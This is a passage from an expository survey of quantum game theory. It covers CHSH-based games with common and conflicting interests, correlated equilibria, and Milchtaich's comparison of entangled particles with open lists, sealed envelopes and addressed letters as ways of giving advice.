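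Khan and colleagues defend the change of rules by comparing it with mixed strategies. Game theorists routinely extend a game by letting players randomise, and Khan and colleagues see quantum moves as another such extension, which still contains the original game. The comparison is only partly convincing, because a player can toss a coin without anyone's cooperation, but a prisoner can play Q only if the interrogator supplies entangled qubits and agrees to abide by the measurement. Brunner and Linden add that the quantum advantage in these games depends on restricting which operations the players may use.

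The CHSH game avoids the main objections, and van Enk and Pike themselves recommended studying games based on Bell inequalities. The CHSH game's types, actions and payoffs stay the same whether or not the players have particles. Replacing the particles with a classical centre would also make the players reveal their types, because the centre could match the quantum odds only if they told it which measurements they wanted to make. In a quantised game, by contrast, the players could telephone their moves to a centre that calculates the payoffs, as La Mura remarks, and nothing would be lost because the referee handles both qubits anyway.

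## Giving the players conflicting interests

In the CHSH game Alice and Bob always get the same payoff, so neither has a reason to disobey advice that helps the pair. Pappa and colleagues asked whether entangled particles can also help two players who disagree about which outcome is best. This was open to doubt because certain tasks for players who distrust each other, such as tossing a fair coin at a distance, remain impossible even with quantum equipment.

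Their game joins the CHSH rule to the battle of the sexes. The types are again two fair coin tosses. These are the payoffs, with Alice's first:

| Actions (a, b) | Types 0,0 or 0,1 or 1,0 | Types 1,1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1, 1/2 | 0, 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 3/4, 3/4 |
| 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 3/4, 3/4 |
| 1, 1 | 1/2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Both players get a payoff of zero in a round that would lose the CHSH game and a positive payoff in a round that would win it. But when they win by playing the same number, Alice gets a higher payoff if both play 0, and Bob gets a higher payoff if both play 1.

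### A fixed total and a dispute over its division

In every winning cell the two payoffs add up to 3/2. If F_A and F_B are the players' average payoffs, then

F_A + F_B = 3/2 × winning probability = 3/4 + 3S/16.

The players' total expected payoff is 3/2 times their probability of winning the CHSH game, so the limits on that probability also limit the total. It is at most 3/2 × 3/4 = 1.125 with classical advice, 3/2 × 0.854 ≈ 1.28 with entangled particles, and 1.5 with a PR box.

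The next table gives the average payoffs for all sixteen plans, in sixteenths. Bold type marks the Nash equilibria.

| | Bob: always 0 | Bob: always 1 | Bob: copy type | Bob: flip type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Alice: always 0** | 12, 6 | 3, 3 | **11, 7** | 4, 2 |
| **Alice: always 1** | 3, 3 | 6, 12 | 2, 4 | 7, 11 |
| **Alice: copy type** | 11, 7 | 2, 4 | 4, 2 | **9, 9** |
| **Alice: flip type** | 4, 2 | **7, 11** | 9, 9 | 2, 4 |

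One equilibrium is fair and gives each player a payoff of 9/16. The other two give one player 11/16 and the other 7/16. Tossing a coin between the two unfair equilibria also gives each player 9/16 on average. No fair classical arrangement can give them more, because their combined classical payoff is at most 9/8.

If the players share an entangled pair and use the CHSH measurements, each of the two winning outcomes has probability 0.427 for every pair of types. Each player's expected payoff is then 3/4 × 0.854, or 0.640. This is half the quantum maximum for their combined payoff, so no fair quantum strategy can give either player more.

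| Advice | Alice | Bob | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, fair equilibrium | 0.5625 | 0.5625 | 1.125 |
| None, equilibrium favouring Alice | 0.6875 | 0.4375 | 1.125 |
| None, equilibrium favouring Bob | 0.4375 | 0.6875 | 1.125 |
| Entangled pair | 0.640 | 0.640 | 1.280 |
| PR box | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.5 |

Entanglement raises the value of a fair compromise by about 14 per cent, to 0.640, but it does not end the dispute. Alice and Bob would each still prefer the classical equilibrium that favours them, which gives the favoured player 0.6875.

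### Why neither player deviates

In a common-payoff game, the best strategy is always an equilibrium. When interests conflict, Alice might gain at Bob's expense even while their total payoff falls, so the quantum strategy might not be an equilibrium. Pappa and colleagues checked this with semidefinite programming, a numerical method for optimising over matrices. They fixed one player's measurements, computed the other player's best reply, and found that it was the measurement the strategy prescribes.

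The same result can be worked out by hand. Let m0 and m1 be the probabilities that Alice plays 0 when her type is 0 and when it is 1, and let n0 and n1 be the same for Bob. The players' payoffs differ only when they win by matching, and then Alice is ahead by 1/2 if both play 0 and behind by 1/2 if both play 1. Averaging over the types gives

F_A − F_B = (2m0 + 2n0 + m1 + n1 − 3)/8.

So each player gets half the total, plus or minus half of this lead. Alice can try to improve her payoff by winning more often or by playing 0 more often.

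The pair they share is *maximally entangled*, which means that each qubit taken alone gives 0 exactly half the time, whatever direction its owner measures along. Alice therefore cannot change the lead by turning her measurement, and can only lower the winning probability, which is already at the quantum maximum. To play 0 more often, she has to ignore her particle in some rounds. If she always plays 0 when her type is 0, she gains 0.063 from her half of the increased lead, but she loses 0.133 from her half of the reduced total because she now wins only half of those rounds. If she ignores the particle when her type is 1, she loses the same amount and gains only 0.031. Any other measurement with two results is equivalent to choosing at random between measuring along some direction, always playing 0 and always playing 1, so Alice has no better option. The same reasoning applies to Bob.

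### The game with real photons

Pappa and colleagues also played this game with the photon source that gave S = 2.645, whose pairs had a *fidelity* (overlap with the ideal state) of 0.925. The total payoff expected from this S is 1.246, exactly the sum of the measured payoffs, 0.621 for Alice and 0.625 for Bob. This is well above the classical limit of 1.125 and a little below the quantum limit of 1.28. The researchers attribute the small difference between the players to imperfect equipment, and suggest removing it with a shared random bit that tells both players to reverse their actions in half the rounds. Reversing both actions never changes whether the pair wins, but it swaps the outcome Alice prefers with the one Bob prefers.

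They counted photon pairs for each of the four combinations of measurements and calculated the payoffs from the frequencies. This shows that the equipment can produce the required behaviour, but it doesn't test the incentives, since there were no players who might have deviated. The incentives should still hold with this much noise, though. When Alice has type 0 and her measurement result is 1, playing 1 gives her a payoff of 1/2 if Bob also plays 1, while playing 0 gives her 1 if he plays 0. She does better by playing 1 as long as the actions would match more than two thirds of the time, and the photon measurements met the winning condition in about 83 per cent of rounds. *Experimental demonstration of conflicting interest nonlocal games using superconducting qubits* (2018) extended such tests to six games, using superconducting qubits instead of photons.

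### Beating an unfair equilibrium

Roy, Mukherjee and colleagues showed in *Nonlocal correlations* (2016) that quantum advice from a maximally entangled pair cannot give Alice more than 0.6875 and Bob more than 0.4375 at the same time, so it cannot lead both to leave the equilibrium that favours Alice. This follows from the lead formula. If both players measure their qubits, the lead is zero and Alice gets at most 0.640. If one of them ignores their qubit for some type, the players' total payoff can no longer exceed the classical total.

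In a less entangled state, 0.9|00⟩ + 0.44|11⟩, each qubit is more likely to be measured as 0 than as 1. With suitable measurements Alice gets 0.7066 and Bob gets 0.5163, so both do better than in the unfair equilibrium. However, this strategy is not an equilibrium, because Bob can rotate his measurements to raise his payoff to 0.5213, which lowers Alice's to 0.6981. With this state, the direction he chooses affects how often he plays 0, so he can accept a slightly lower winning probability to reduce Alice's lead.

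Roy and colleagues then found that the largest total this state allows is 1.2266, of which Alice gets 0.6978 and Bob 0.5288. This is not an equilibrium either, because near the maximum of S, rotating Bob's measurement slightly barely lowers the winning probability but changes how often he plays 0 in proportion to the rotation.

An equilibrium that beats the unfair one for both players does exist if the source may also toss coins. Suppose first that it uses only classical advice, and recommends these plans:

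| Alice's plan | Bob's plan | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| always 0 | always 0 | 25/31 |
| copy type | always 0 | 5/31 |
| copy type | flip type | 1/31 |

Nobody gains by disobeying the advice. When Bob hears "always 0", for example, he thinks Alice is five times as likely to play always 0 as to copy her type. His expected payoff is (5 × 6 + 7)/6 sixteenths if he obeys and (5 × 7 + 2)/6 sixteenths if he copies his own type, which are equal. This advice gives Alice 0.734 and Bob 0.391. If a public random draw selects this advice two thirds of the time and a maximally entangled pair one third of the time, the mixture is also an equilibrium, because both parts are, and it gives Alice 0.703 and Bob 0.474.

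Both figures are better than 0.6875 and 0.4375. But Alice would do even better with the classical advice alone, so improving on one unfair equilibrium doesn't mean that both players would choose entanglement over every alternative.

Roy and colleagues also varied Bob's payoffs. If he gets more than 1 for either kind of match, he earns more than Alice from every match, and the game has no fair classical equilibrium for comparison.

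### Can both players beat every classical equilibrium?

Rai and Paul (2017), in *Strong quantum solutions in conflicting-interest Bayesian games*, set a higher standard by requiring that each player get more from entanglement than from the classical correlated equilibrium that favours that player most. They modified the payoffs with a number ε between 0 and 3/4.

| Actions (a, b) | Types 0,0 or 0,1 or 1,0 | Types 1,1 |
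|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1 − ε, 1/2 + ε | 0, 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 3/4, 3/4 |
| 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 3/4 − ε, 3/4 + ε |
| 1, 1 | 1/2, 1 | 0, 0 |

The two payoffs in each winning cell still add up to 3/2, so the players' combined payoff has the same limits as before, but Bob now has an advantage. With the CHSH measurements, Alice gets 0.427 × (3/2 − ε) and Bob gets 0.427 × (3/2 + ε). Rai and Paul proved algebraically that this is an equilibrium for every ε in the range, and claimed that it meets the higher standard when ε is between about 0.34 and 0.47.

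When ε = 3/8, entanglement gives Alice a payoff of 0.480 and Bob 0.800. The game's three pure-strategy equilibria give Alice at most 0.469 and Bob at most 0.750. Both players therefore do better with entanglement than in any of these equilibria, and better than if they used a shared coin toss to choose among them.

The claim about all classical correlated equilibria is wrong, however. It depends on a lemma that no such equilibrium ever tells Bob to copy his type. The argument for the lemma is that Bob has a better reply to each of Alice's plans. That is true if he knows her plan, but advice can leave him unsure of it. Let the source recommend these plans in the ratio 50 : 5 : 1:

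| Alice's plan | Bob's plan | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| always 0 | copy type | 50 |
| flip type | copy type | 5 |
| flip type | always 1 | 1 |

When Bob hears "copy type", Alice's plan is ten times as likely to be always playing 0 as flipping her type. His best reply is always playing 0 against the first plan and always playing 1 against the second. Each reply does badly against the other plan, so copying his type is the best compromise, with an average payoff of 0.628 compared with 0.617 for always playing 0. Alice has no reason to disobey either. She gets 0.496, more than the 0.480 she gets with entanglement. Similar advice works for every ε in the range Rai and Paul give.

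A PR box does meet their standard. At ε = 3/8, it gives Alice a payoff of 0.5625 and Bob 0.9375, while no classical strategy gives Alice more than 0.5 or Bob more than 0.781.

Entanglement can also give both players more than any classical strategy if their interests conflict less. If the payoffs of 1 and 1/2 for a match in the original game are changed to 0.85 and 0.65, the players still disagree about which match is better, and the quantum strategy is still an equilibrium, giving each player 0.640. The most that either player can get from any classical strategy is now 3/4 × 0.85, or 0.6375. So whether both players prefer entanglement to every classical alternative depends on how much they disagree. Entanglement raises the CHSH winning probability by about 14 per cent over the classical maximum, which cannot make up for losing a much larger private benefit.

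### Less entanglement as better advice

For the CHSH game, more entanglement is always better. Up to rotations by each player, any pure state of two qubits has the form

cos θ |00⟩ + sin θ |11⟩,

with θ between 0, where the qubits are unentangled, and 45 degrees, where they are maximally entangled. The largest S rises steadily with θ. Banik, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2017), in *Two-Qubit Pure Entanglement as Optimal Social Welfare Resource in Bayesian Game*, showed that this ranking depends on the payoffs. For every entangled state of this form, they found a game in which that state gives the players the highest total.

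Their games reward Alice for playing 0 when her type is 0. The total payoff is

(12 + η(S + 2ζ m0))/16,

where ζ, between 0 and 2, sets the size of this bonus relative to S, and η sets the importance of both relative to the rest of the payoffs. A maximally entangled pair gives m0 = 1/2 if Alice measures it, so she rarely collects the bonus. A pair that leans towards 0 collects more of it, at the cost of a lower S. The best compromise for a given ζ is the state that satisfies

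ζ = 2/√(1 + 2 tan² 2θ).

For θ = 22.5 degrees this gives ζ = 1.155. With η = 16, the best total is 5.17 for players who share this state and 5.06 for players with classical advice. Players who always measured a maximally entangled pair would get at most 4.73, so they would do better by ignoring the pair and using classical advice.

Banik and colleagues also require that neither player gets less than in the classical equilibrium. Bob's payoff includes a small term that lowers it when Alice plays 0 more often than he does, and this can outweigh his gain if the state has very little entanglement. At η = 16 the condition holds for θ above about 7 degrees, and at η = 256 for θ above about 2 degrees. Since η can be arbitrarily large, every entangled state meets the condition in some game.

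They call the result a *social welfare solution*, meaning the largest sum of payoffs that leaves neither player worse off than before. It is not generally an equilibrium. Bob can gain by turning his measurement for type 0 slightly towards 0 degrees, although in the example this gains him only about 0.0001, compared with 0.05 from entanglement. To remedy this in the similar solutions of Roy and colleagues, Rai and Paul suggest that the source could hand out sealed boxes that make fixed measurements. The players could then ignore or reverse a result but could not change the measurement angle.

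In all these games, entangled players can raise the total payoff above the classical maximum only by violating a Bell inequality. This is because the total is a Bell expression, either S itself or S with a bonus added, and some classical equilibrium already achieves the largest total that any classical strategy can. The conflict of interest affects how the players divide the gain and whether they follow the prescribed strategy, but the gain in total payoff is still the Bell violation measured in payoffs. Wang and colleagues have since found games in which this link does not hold, which a later section describes.

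### Knowing the other player's type

Pappa and colleagues found their game by combining two existing ones. Koniorczyk, Bodor and Pintér (2020), in *Ex ante versus ex post equilibria in classical Bayesian games with a nonlocal resource*, noticed that it fits a general recipe, as did every other two-player game with a quantum advantage they knew of:

1. Choose a no-signalling behaviour that is a corner of the set of all such behaviours and is not local. The PR box is one.
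2. For each pair of types, choose payoffs for which the box's two actions form a correlated equilibrium of the game the players would face if both knew both types.
3. Make sure that no local behaviour gives as high an average payoff as the box.

The second step only requires the payoffs to satisfy some linear inequalities, so each box leads to infinitely many games. Koniorczyk and colleagues expect most of them to have a quantum advantage, but the recipe doesn't guarantee it. For example, when the types in the CHSH game are biased enough, a PR box still helps but entangled particles do not.

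The recipe uses a demanding test for advice. Game theorists distinguish three stages at which a player might consider deviating: *ex ante*, when nobody knows any types; *interim*, when each player knows only their own; and *ex post*, when both players know both.

It makes no difference whether players consider a deviation before or after learning their own type. Alice's average payoff is a weighted sum of her payoffs as type 0 and type 1, and she can change her behaviour for one type without affecting the other. A plan that is best on average is therefore also best for each type that can occur. Learning the other player's type, however, can change which action is best.

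In the game of Pappa and colleagues, the PR box passes the ex post test. Suppose both types are 0 and the box outputs 1 for Alice. She knows that Bob will play 1 as well, so she gets 1/2 by playing 1 and nothing by playing 0, even though she would rather they both played 0. The quantum measurement results also pass. If Alice's result is 1, her expected payoff is 0.854 × 1/2, or 0.427, from playing 1 and 0.146 from playing 0.

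When the players use entangled particles, this protection starts only after they measure. If Alice learned Bob's type before measuring, she could choose a measurement direction that wins every round. The quantum strategy is therefore an equilibrium for players who don't know each other's types when they measure, and they still have reason to follow its recommendations if they learn the types afterwards.

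Koniorczyk and colleagues also found an exception to the recipe, in a game based on a Bell inequality by Vértesi and Bene. The players have a common payoff. Alice has three types, and her third type has three actions, while Bob has two types and two actions. For some versions of the payoffs, the best no-signalling box sometimes tells Alice's third type to play 0, and Bob then plays 0 as well. These are her payoffs in that case:

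| Alice's action | Bob's type is 0 | Bob's type is 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, as advised | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.854 | −1.146 | −0.146 |

Alice follows the advice because she doesn't know Bob's type. If she learned that it was 0, she would switch to 1. The advice is therefore an equilibrium ex ante but not ex post. Koniorczyk and colleagues report a quantum behaviour with the same property for this game.

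### Reaching an equilibrium in every round

An average payoff can hide failures in individual rounds. Even with entanglement, players of the CHSH game lose about 15 per cent of the time. Ambuj, Tushar and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Error Nash Equilibrium*, consider situations in which one failure would be a disaster. They require the players' actions in every round to form a Nash equilibrium of the game defined by the players' actual types, even though neither player knows both types.

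Their first example involves two security analysts at separate data centres, who must choose compatible defences against threats that only one of them can see. Each has three types and four actions. The table of compatible actions is a version of the *magic square*, a puzzle due to the physicists Asher Peres and David Mermin. The puzzle is to fill a three-by-three grid with +1s and −1s so that the product of each row is +1, the product of each of the first two columns is +1 and the product of the third column is −1. This is impossible, because the product of all nine numbers would be +1 going by rows and −1 going by columns. In the game, Alice's type determines which row she fills in, and Bob's type determines which column he fills in. Each has four ways to do this within the rules, and both get 1 if they agree on the cell where the row and column cross.

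Without entanglement, any plan fails for at least one of the nine pairs of types. Players who share two maximally entangled pairs of qubits succeed every time. Each cell stands for a measurement on a player's two qubits. The three measurements in any row or column commute, so a player can make them together, and their results always have the required product. When both players make the measurement for the same cell, they get the same result. Each player fills in only one row or column, so they never need a complete grid.

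Noise makes perfect success impossible, but players still outperform every classical plan if their error rate stays below 1/9, the classical minimum. In the model that Ambuj and colleagues use, which assumes perfect measurements, this holds as long as pure noise replaces the entangled state in less than 2/9 of rounds. They also describe a game for three players with two types and two actions each. Players who share three entangled qubits never fail in it, which no classical plan can achieve.

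For two players with two types and two actions each, they had to add a further demand. The players get 1 each unless they choose the forbidden pair of actions:

| Types (x, y) | Forbidden actions (a, b) |
|---|---|
| 0, 0 | none |
| 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

Players without entanglement can avoid every forbidden pair by always playing 1. Ambuj and colleagues therefore also require that every permitted pair sometimes occurs, including (0, 0) when both types are 0. No classical advice can satisfy both requirements. If a plan plays (0, 0) for those types, then a0 = b0 = 0. The second row of the table then requires b1 = 0 and the third requires a1 = 0, so the players choose the forbidden pair when both types are 1. Players who share any pure entangled state of two qubits can meet both requirements, unless the state is maximally entangled.

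In this smallest game, entangled players earn no more than players who always play 1. Entanglement lets them vary their actions without making a mistake, but the payoffs do not reward this. The magic-square game gives entangled players a higher payoff. But the players have no conflict of interest in any of these games, because every permitted pair of actions gives everyone the same payoff.

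## Changing the payoffs so that players must not know too much

In the games described so far, entangled particles raised the players' total payoff only by violating a Bell inequality. The economist Igal Milchtaich looks for an advantage that does not require such a violation. He considers behaviours that shared random numbers can reproduce, and asks whether players would follow the advice that reproduces them. Sometimes they would not, because they learn too much from it.

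Milchtaich released his paper in 2023 and revised it in August 2025. Its examples keep the two types and two actions of the CHSH game but change the payoffs or the probabilities of the types. His types I and II correspond to 1 and 0 in the notation used here, and his actions +1 and −1 correspond to 0 and 1.

*Implementability of Correlated and Communication Equilibrium Outcomes in Incomplete Information Games* (Milchtaich, 2014) shows that too much information can stop a player from following advice even without quantum physics. In one of its games, an adviser who knows both players' types recommends an action to each. A particular recommendation raises Alice's estimate that Bob has a certain type from 0.5 to 0.6, and she still does best to obey. Now suppose the adviser randomly draws a separate recommendation for each of Alice's two types and tells her both. If they are the same, her estimate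 rises to almost 0.7. One of her types does better by disobeying once the estimate passes 2/3, so learning the recommendation for the type she doesn't have destroys the equilibrium.

### Two coins and three ways to deliver the results

A game from Milchtaich's paper shows why it matters how players receive advice. Alice's and Bob's types are fair coin tosses. If their types are equal, each player gets 2 when their actions match. If their types differ, each gets 3 when both play 0. In all other cases, both get 0.

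An adviser tosses two more coins, one for each type. A player of type 0 follows the first coin and a player of type 1 follows the second, playing 0 for heads and 1 for tails. Players of the same type therefore always match, and players of different types act independently.

Suppose the adviser gives each player two sealed envelopes, marked 0 and 1, and lets them open one. A player who opens the right envelope gets 2 whenever the types are equal, and 3 in a quarter of the other rounds, for an average of 1 + 3/8 = 1.375. A player who opens the wrong envelope can average at most 1.25, so no player gains by cheating and the scheme is an equilibrium.

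It stops being an equilibrium if the players see both results. Suppose the coin for type 0 lands heads and the coin for type 1 lands tails. A player of type 1 is supposed to play 1, which pays 2 if the other player also has type 1, for an average of 1. But this player knows that someone of type 0 will play 0. Playing 0 pays 3 if the other player has type 0, for an average of 1.5.

A different list of instructions would not help. Players with equal types always match, so both players must hold the same list. The argument above rules out any list with different actions for the two types, which leaves only "always 0" and "always 1". With either list, players with different types would also always match, but in the original scheme they match only half the time.

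The behaviour is therefore local, but no classical correlated equilibrium produces it. Auletta and colleagues left open in 2017 whether such a gap exists, but Milchtaich credits this example to his 2014 paper, so an answer was already available. The example also predates the 2026 construction by Wang and colleagues, which they describe as the first example of the gap and which also relies on hidden information.

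Sealed envelopes can also fail, because a player may prefer to open the wrong one. Suppose the two coins are the same as before, but the players get 1 for matching and −1 for differing, except that the payoff is always 0 when both types are 1. If Alice has type 1 and opens the right envelope, she gets 0 on average. Her payoff is 0 if Bob also has type 1, and if he has type 0, he follows the other coin, so the two match only half the time. By opening the envelope for type 0, she can always match him in that case and raise her average to 0.5. The scheme works only if the adviser knows each player's type and gives the player only the result for that type.

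Classical advice can come as an open list, in sealed envelopes or in addressed letters. In all three, the message one player reads does not depend on the other player's type. The three forms differ in how much a player can learn and in whether the player can pretend to have another type.

### A target that no open list can sustain

Milchtaich's main example uses a common payoff and four equally likely pairs of types. Each player gets the following amounts:

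| Actions (a, b) | Types 0,0 or 1,1 | Types 0,1 or 1,0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 15 |
| 0, 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |

When their types are equal, the players want to act differently. When their types differ, they both want to play 0. The target is this behaviour:

| Types | a = 0, b = 0 | a = 0, b = 1 | a = 1, b = 0 | a = 1, b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0,0 or 1,1 | 9/68 | 25/68 | 25/68 | 9/68 |
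| 0,1 or 1,0 | 32/68 | 2/68 | 2/68 | 32/68 |

Equal types earn 4 × 50/68, or 2.94, and different types earn 15 × 32/68, or 7.06. The overall average is exactly 5.

A player who learns only the action meant for their actual type expects a higher payoff from taking it than from deviating. Suppose Alice is told to play 1. If she obeys, she gets 4 when Bob has the same type and plays 0, which happens with probability 25/68, so her expected payoff is 1.47. If she plays 0 instead, she gets 4 with probability 9/68 and 15 with probability 2/68, so her expected payoff is 0.97. When told to play 0, she expects 8.53 from obeying and 0.53 from disobeying.

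The target also satisfies every Bell inequality. The correlations are −8/17 for equal types and 15/17 for different types, so S is 30/17, or 1.76. The other three sums are 1.76, −0.94 and −0.94. By Fine's theorem, shared random numbers can reproduce the behaviour, and Milchtaich gives a set of plans that does so:

| Alice's plan | Bob's plan | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| copy type | flip type | 23/68 |
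| flip type | copy type | 23/68 |
| always 0 | always 0 | 9/68 |
| always 1 | always 1 | 9/68 |
| always 0 | always 1 | 2/68 |
| always 1 | always 0 | 2/68 |

When Alice receives the plan "always 1", as she does in 16 per cent of rounds, she can infer that Bob's plan is either "always 1" or "always 0". If he always plays 1, she gets nothing by obeying and 2 on average by playing 0. If he always plays 0, she gets 2 by obeying and 7.5 by playing 0. She therefore does better by disobeying in both cases, whichever type she has.

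Other mixtures of plans reproduce the same behaviour, and one of them might have avoided this problem. Milchtaich used a computer to show that none does. The result also has a short proof by hand. Suppose some scheme tells Alice "always 1", and let n0 and n1 be the chances, given this message, that Bob plays 0 with type 0 and with type 1. If Alice's type is 0, she expects 2n0 from playing 1 and 2(1 − n0) + 7.5n1 from playing 0. For type 1, n0 and n1 change places. Both of her types will obey only if

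4n0 ≥ 2 + 7.5n1 and 4n1 ≥ 2 + 7.5n0.

Adding these gives 4(n0 + n1) ≥ 4 + 7.5(n0 + n1), which is impossible because probabilities cannot be negative. So in a classical correlated equilibrium of this game, a player is never told to play 1 with both types.

In the target behaviour, however, each of Alice's types plays 1 half the time. If the two types never play 1 on the same list, then on every list exactly one of them plays 1, and her two actions are always opposite. Whenever one type matches Bob, the other does not, so E(1,0) = −E(0,0). The target has E(1,0) = 15/17 and E(0,0) = −8/17, so no open list can sustain it.

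### How an entangled pair hides the other instruction

Let the players share the usual pair, (|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2, and play their measurement results. Bob's equipment lets him measure at 0 degrees, which he does if his type is 0, or at 45 degrees, which he does if it is 1. Alice can choose any direction. If her type is 0 and she measures at an angle α, her expected payoff is

2 sin²α + 3.75 cos²(α − 45°) = 2.875 − cos 2α + 1.875 sin 2α.

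The first term is the payoff from differing from Bob when he has type 0, and the second is the payoff from both playing 0 when he has type 1. The maximum is 5, at an angle of about 59 degrees. If she ignores her particle and plays 0, she gets 4.75. By symmetry, her best direction with type 1 is about −14 degrees.

| x, y | Alice's direction | Bob's direction | Angle between them | Chance of a match |
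|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 59° | 0° | 59° | 9/34 |
| 0, 1 | 59° | 45° | 14° | 32/34 |
| 1, 0 | −14° | 0° | 14° | 32/34 |
| 1, 1 | −14° | 45° | 59° | 9/34 |

These are the target's match rates. Milchtaich describes the same arrangement with spins. When the players' types are equal, the angle between their directions is arctan(−15/8) by his formula, or about −62 degrees. Polarisation angles are half the corresponding spin angles, so this becomes −31 degrees. His particles give opposite results along a shared direction, so we add 90 degrees to get the 59 degrees above.

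Bob has no reason to deviate either. He gets 5 by making the measurement for his actual type and at most 4.75 by making the other one, whatever he does with the result. He also cannot learn both instructions, because the two measurements are incompatible. Neither player ever receives the message "always 1", although each plays 1 half the time with either type.

Sealed envelopes would also work in this game. The adviser could draw a row from the table of six plans and put each player's two actions in separate envelopes. A player who opened the wrong envelope would again get at most 4.75. Milchtaich proves that when two players have two types and two actions each, and every pair of types can occur, sealed envelopes can sustain any belief-invariant communication equilibrium that satisfies the Bell inequalities. In practice, someone has to stop a player from opening both paper envelopes, whereas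 making one of two incompatible measurements spoils the other.

The players do not earn more with the entangled pair than they could without it. If both always play 0, they get 15 whenever their types differ, or 7.5 on average. This is a Nash equilibrium, because a player who switched to 1 would expect only 2. An open list can also give an average of 5. For example, an adviser could tell one player to copy their type and the other to flip theirs in 20 rounds out of 23, with each player equally likely to get either plan. In the other three rounds, the adviser would give both players the same plan, with the two plans equally likely. Each player then expects 5 from obeying, 4.75 from always playing 0 and less from anything else. However, classical advice cannot sustain the particular set of sixteen probabilities in the target behaviour.

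### When the wrong envelope is tempting

Sealed envelopes fail in another of Milchtaich's games, but entangled particles still work. The players get 1 if their actions match and −1 if they differ, whatever their types are. The types are now correlated, and they are never both 1. The target behaviour has these correlations:

| Types (x, y) | Probability | Target correlation | Chance of a match |
|---|---|---|---|
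| 0, 0 | 0.4 | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0, 1 | 0.3 | √3/2, about 0.866 | 0.933 |
| 1, 0 | 0.3 | √3/2, about 0.866 | 0.933 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | not specified | not specified |

Two players of type 0 usually fail to match, while a player of type 0 and a player of type 1 usually succeed. A player of type 0 is therefore tempted to pass as type 1. Only a bad outcome when the other player really has type 1 can deter this. Both players then use the advice for type 1, which never happens if everyone is honest, so the adviser can make their actions differ without changing the target behaviour.

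How strong must the deterrent be? Weighting each case by its probability, an honest player of type 0 gets

0.3 × 0.866 + 0.4 × (−0.5) = 0.060.

A player of type 0 who uses the advice for type 1 gets

0.3 × E(1,1) + 0.4 × 0.866 = 0.3 × E(1,1) + 0.346.

Players benefit from being honest only if E(1,1) is at most −(√3/6 + 2/3), or about −0.955. Milchtaich's printed formula lacks the minus sign, but his decimal value is correct.

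The contents of sealed envelopes must obey the CHSH inequality, because all four actions are on paper before anyone chooses an envelope. With the three target correlations, S ≤ 2 becomes

E(1,1) ≥ −0.5 + 0.866 + 0.866 − 2, or about −0.768.

The envelopes can make two players who both open "1" differ at most 88.4 per cent of the time, but deterring the cheat requires 97.8 per cent. So no choice of contents can both produce the target behaviour and keep players of type 0 honest.

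Entangled particles can make these two players differ every time. Alice measures at 75 degrees if her type is 0 and at 0 degrees if it is 1. Bob measures at 15 degrees if his type is 0 and at 90 degrees if it is 1. The angle between their directions is 60 degrees when both types are 0 and 15 degrees when the types differ, as the target requires. If both measure as type 1, their directions are at right angles, so their results never match. A player of type 0 who measures as type 1 then gets −0.3 + 0.346 = 0.046. The player gets slightly more, 0.060, from measuring honestly, which is enough for an equilibrium.

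Players of type 1 have no reason to cheat. They match 93 per cent of the time if they are honest, but only 25 per cent of the time if they measure as type 0, or 75 per cent if they also reverse their result.

With E(1,1) = −1, S is about 2.23, so the particles violate the CHSH inequality. The violation involves a pair of types that never occurs, so nobody could detect it from a record of honest play, and it matters only because it makes cheating unattractive.

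Addressed letters can also sustain the target, because players who receive only the letter for their actual type cannot cheat. The adviser can set E(1,1) to −0.768. A mediator who collects reports from both players could also sustain the target by recommending different actions whenever both report "1". With particles, the penalty also depends on both choices, but nobody has to know or collect the types.

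As in the game that pays 4 and 15, the players would do better to ignore the advice. The target gives them 0.32 on average, but they would get 1 if both always played 0.

### Who controls the measurements

Both of these quantum equilibria depend on equipment that limits the players' choices. Auletta and colleagues let a player make any measurement, but Milchtaich's source can supply devices with a fixed set of measurements, and a player considers only those. Milchtaich notes this difference, which determines whether the two examples work as described.

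In the game that pays 4 and 15, Bob could gain if he were free to turn his measurement from 0 to about −20 degrees when he has type 0, and from 45 to about 65 degrees when he has type 1. If Alice kept her directions, his expected payoff would rise from 5 to 5.64, and so would hers. In the second game, a player of type 0 gets 0.085 on average from the prescribed measurement. Alice could raise this average to 0.293 by measuring at about 38 degrees instead of 75.

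These calculations concern one entangled pair and do not rule out other ways to reach the same targets. The first target satisfies the Bell inequalities, so reaching it doesn't determine the players' state the way a perfect CHSH score would. Another state might produce the same behaviour without giving Bob a better measurement.

In *Improving social welfare in non-cooperative games with different types of quantum resources*, Abbott, Mhalla and Pocreau (2022) settled this point for a three-player game. Either exactly one player has type 1 or all three do, and these four cases are equally likely. When one player has type 1, the players win if an even number of them play 1. When all three have type 1, they win if an odd number play 1. Players who share three entangled qubits can win every time, while classical players can win at most three quarters of the time.

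If both of the first player's directions are turned by 22.5 degrees, the group wins only 85.4 per cent of rounds. If the first player's device can measure only in those two directions, that player cannot do better, and the arrangement is an equilibrium. If free to choose any measurement, the first player would turn the directions back, and the group would win every round. Abbott and colleagues used self-testing to prove that no other state or measurements could make this behaviour an equilibrium for players with free choice.

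They also proved that supplied devices never remove an equilibrium, because if nobody can gain by deviating when every measurement is available, nobody can gain when only some are. The added equilibrium in this example is worse for everyone than winning every round, but their calculations suggest that in some games with conflicting interests, players can reach better equilibria when they have less freedom.

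### Where the advantage comes from

Milchtaich proves three theorems about what quantum equipment must offer to go beyond each kind of classical advice. Suppose first that every player has only one possible measurement. Its result is then an ordinary message, which the player receives whatever their type. Such equipment sustains exactly the classical correlated equilibria, and if we ignore incentives, the behaviours it can produce are exactly the local ones. Going beyond either set therefore requires a choice among measurements.

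Letting a player choose which measurement to make can sustain equilibria that an open list cannot, even when the player's measurements are all compatible. Such equipment sustains the same equilibria as sealed envelopes, and the proof converts each into the other. Compatible measurements share a set of states in which every measurement has a definite result. A classical adviser can pick one of these states with its Born-rule probability and seal the result of each measurement in a separate envelope.

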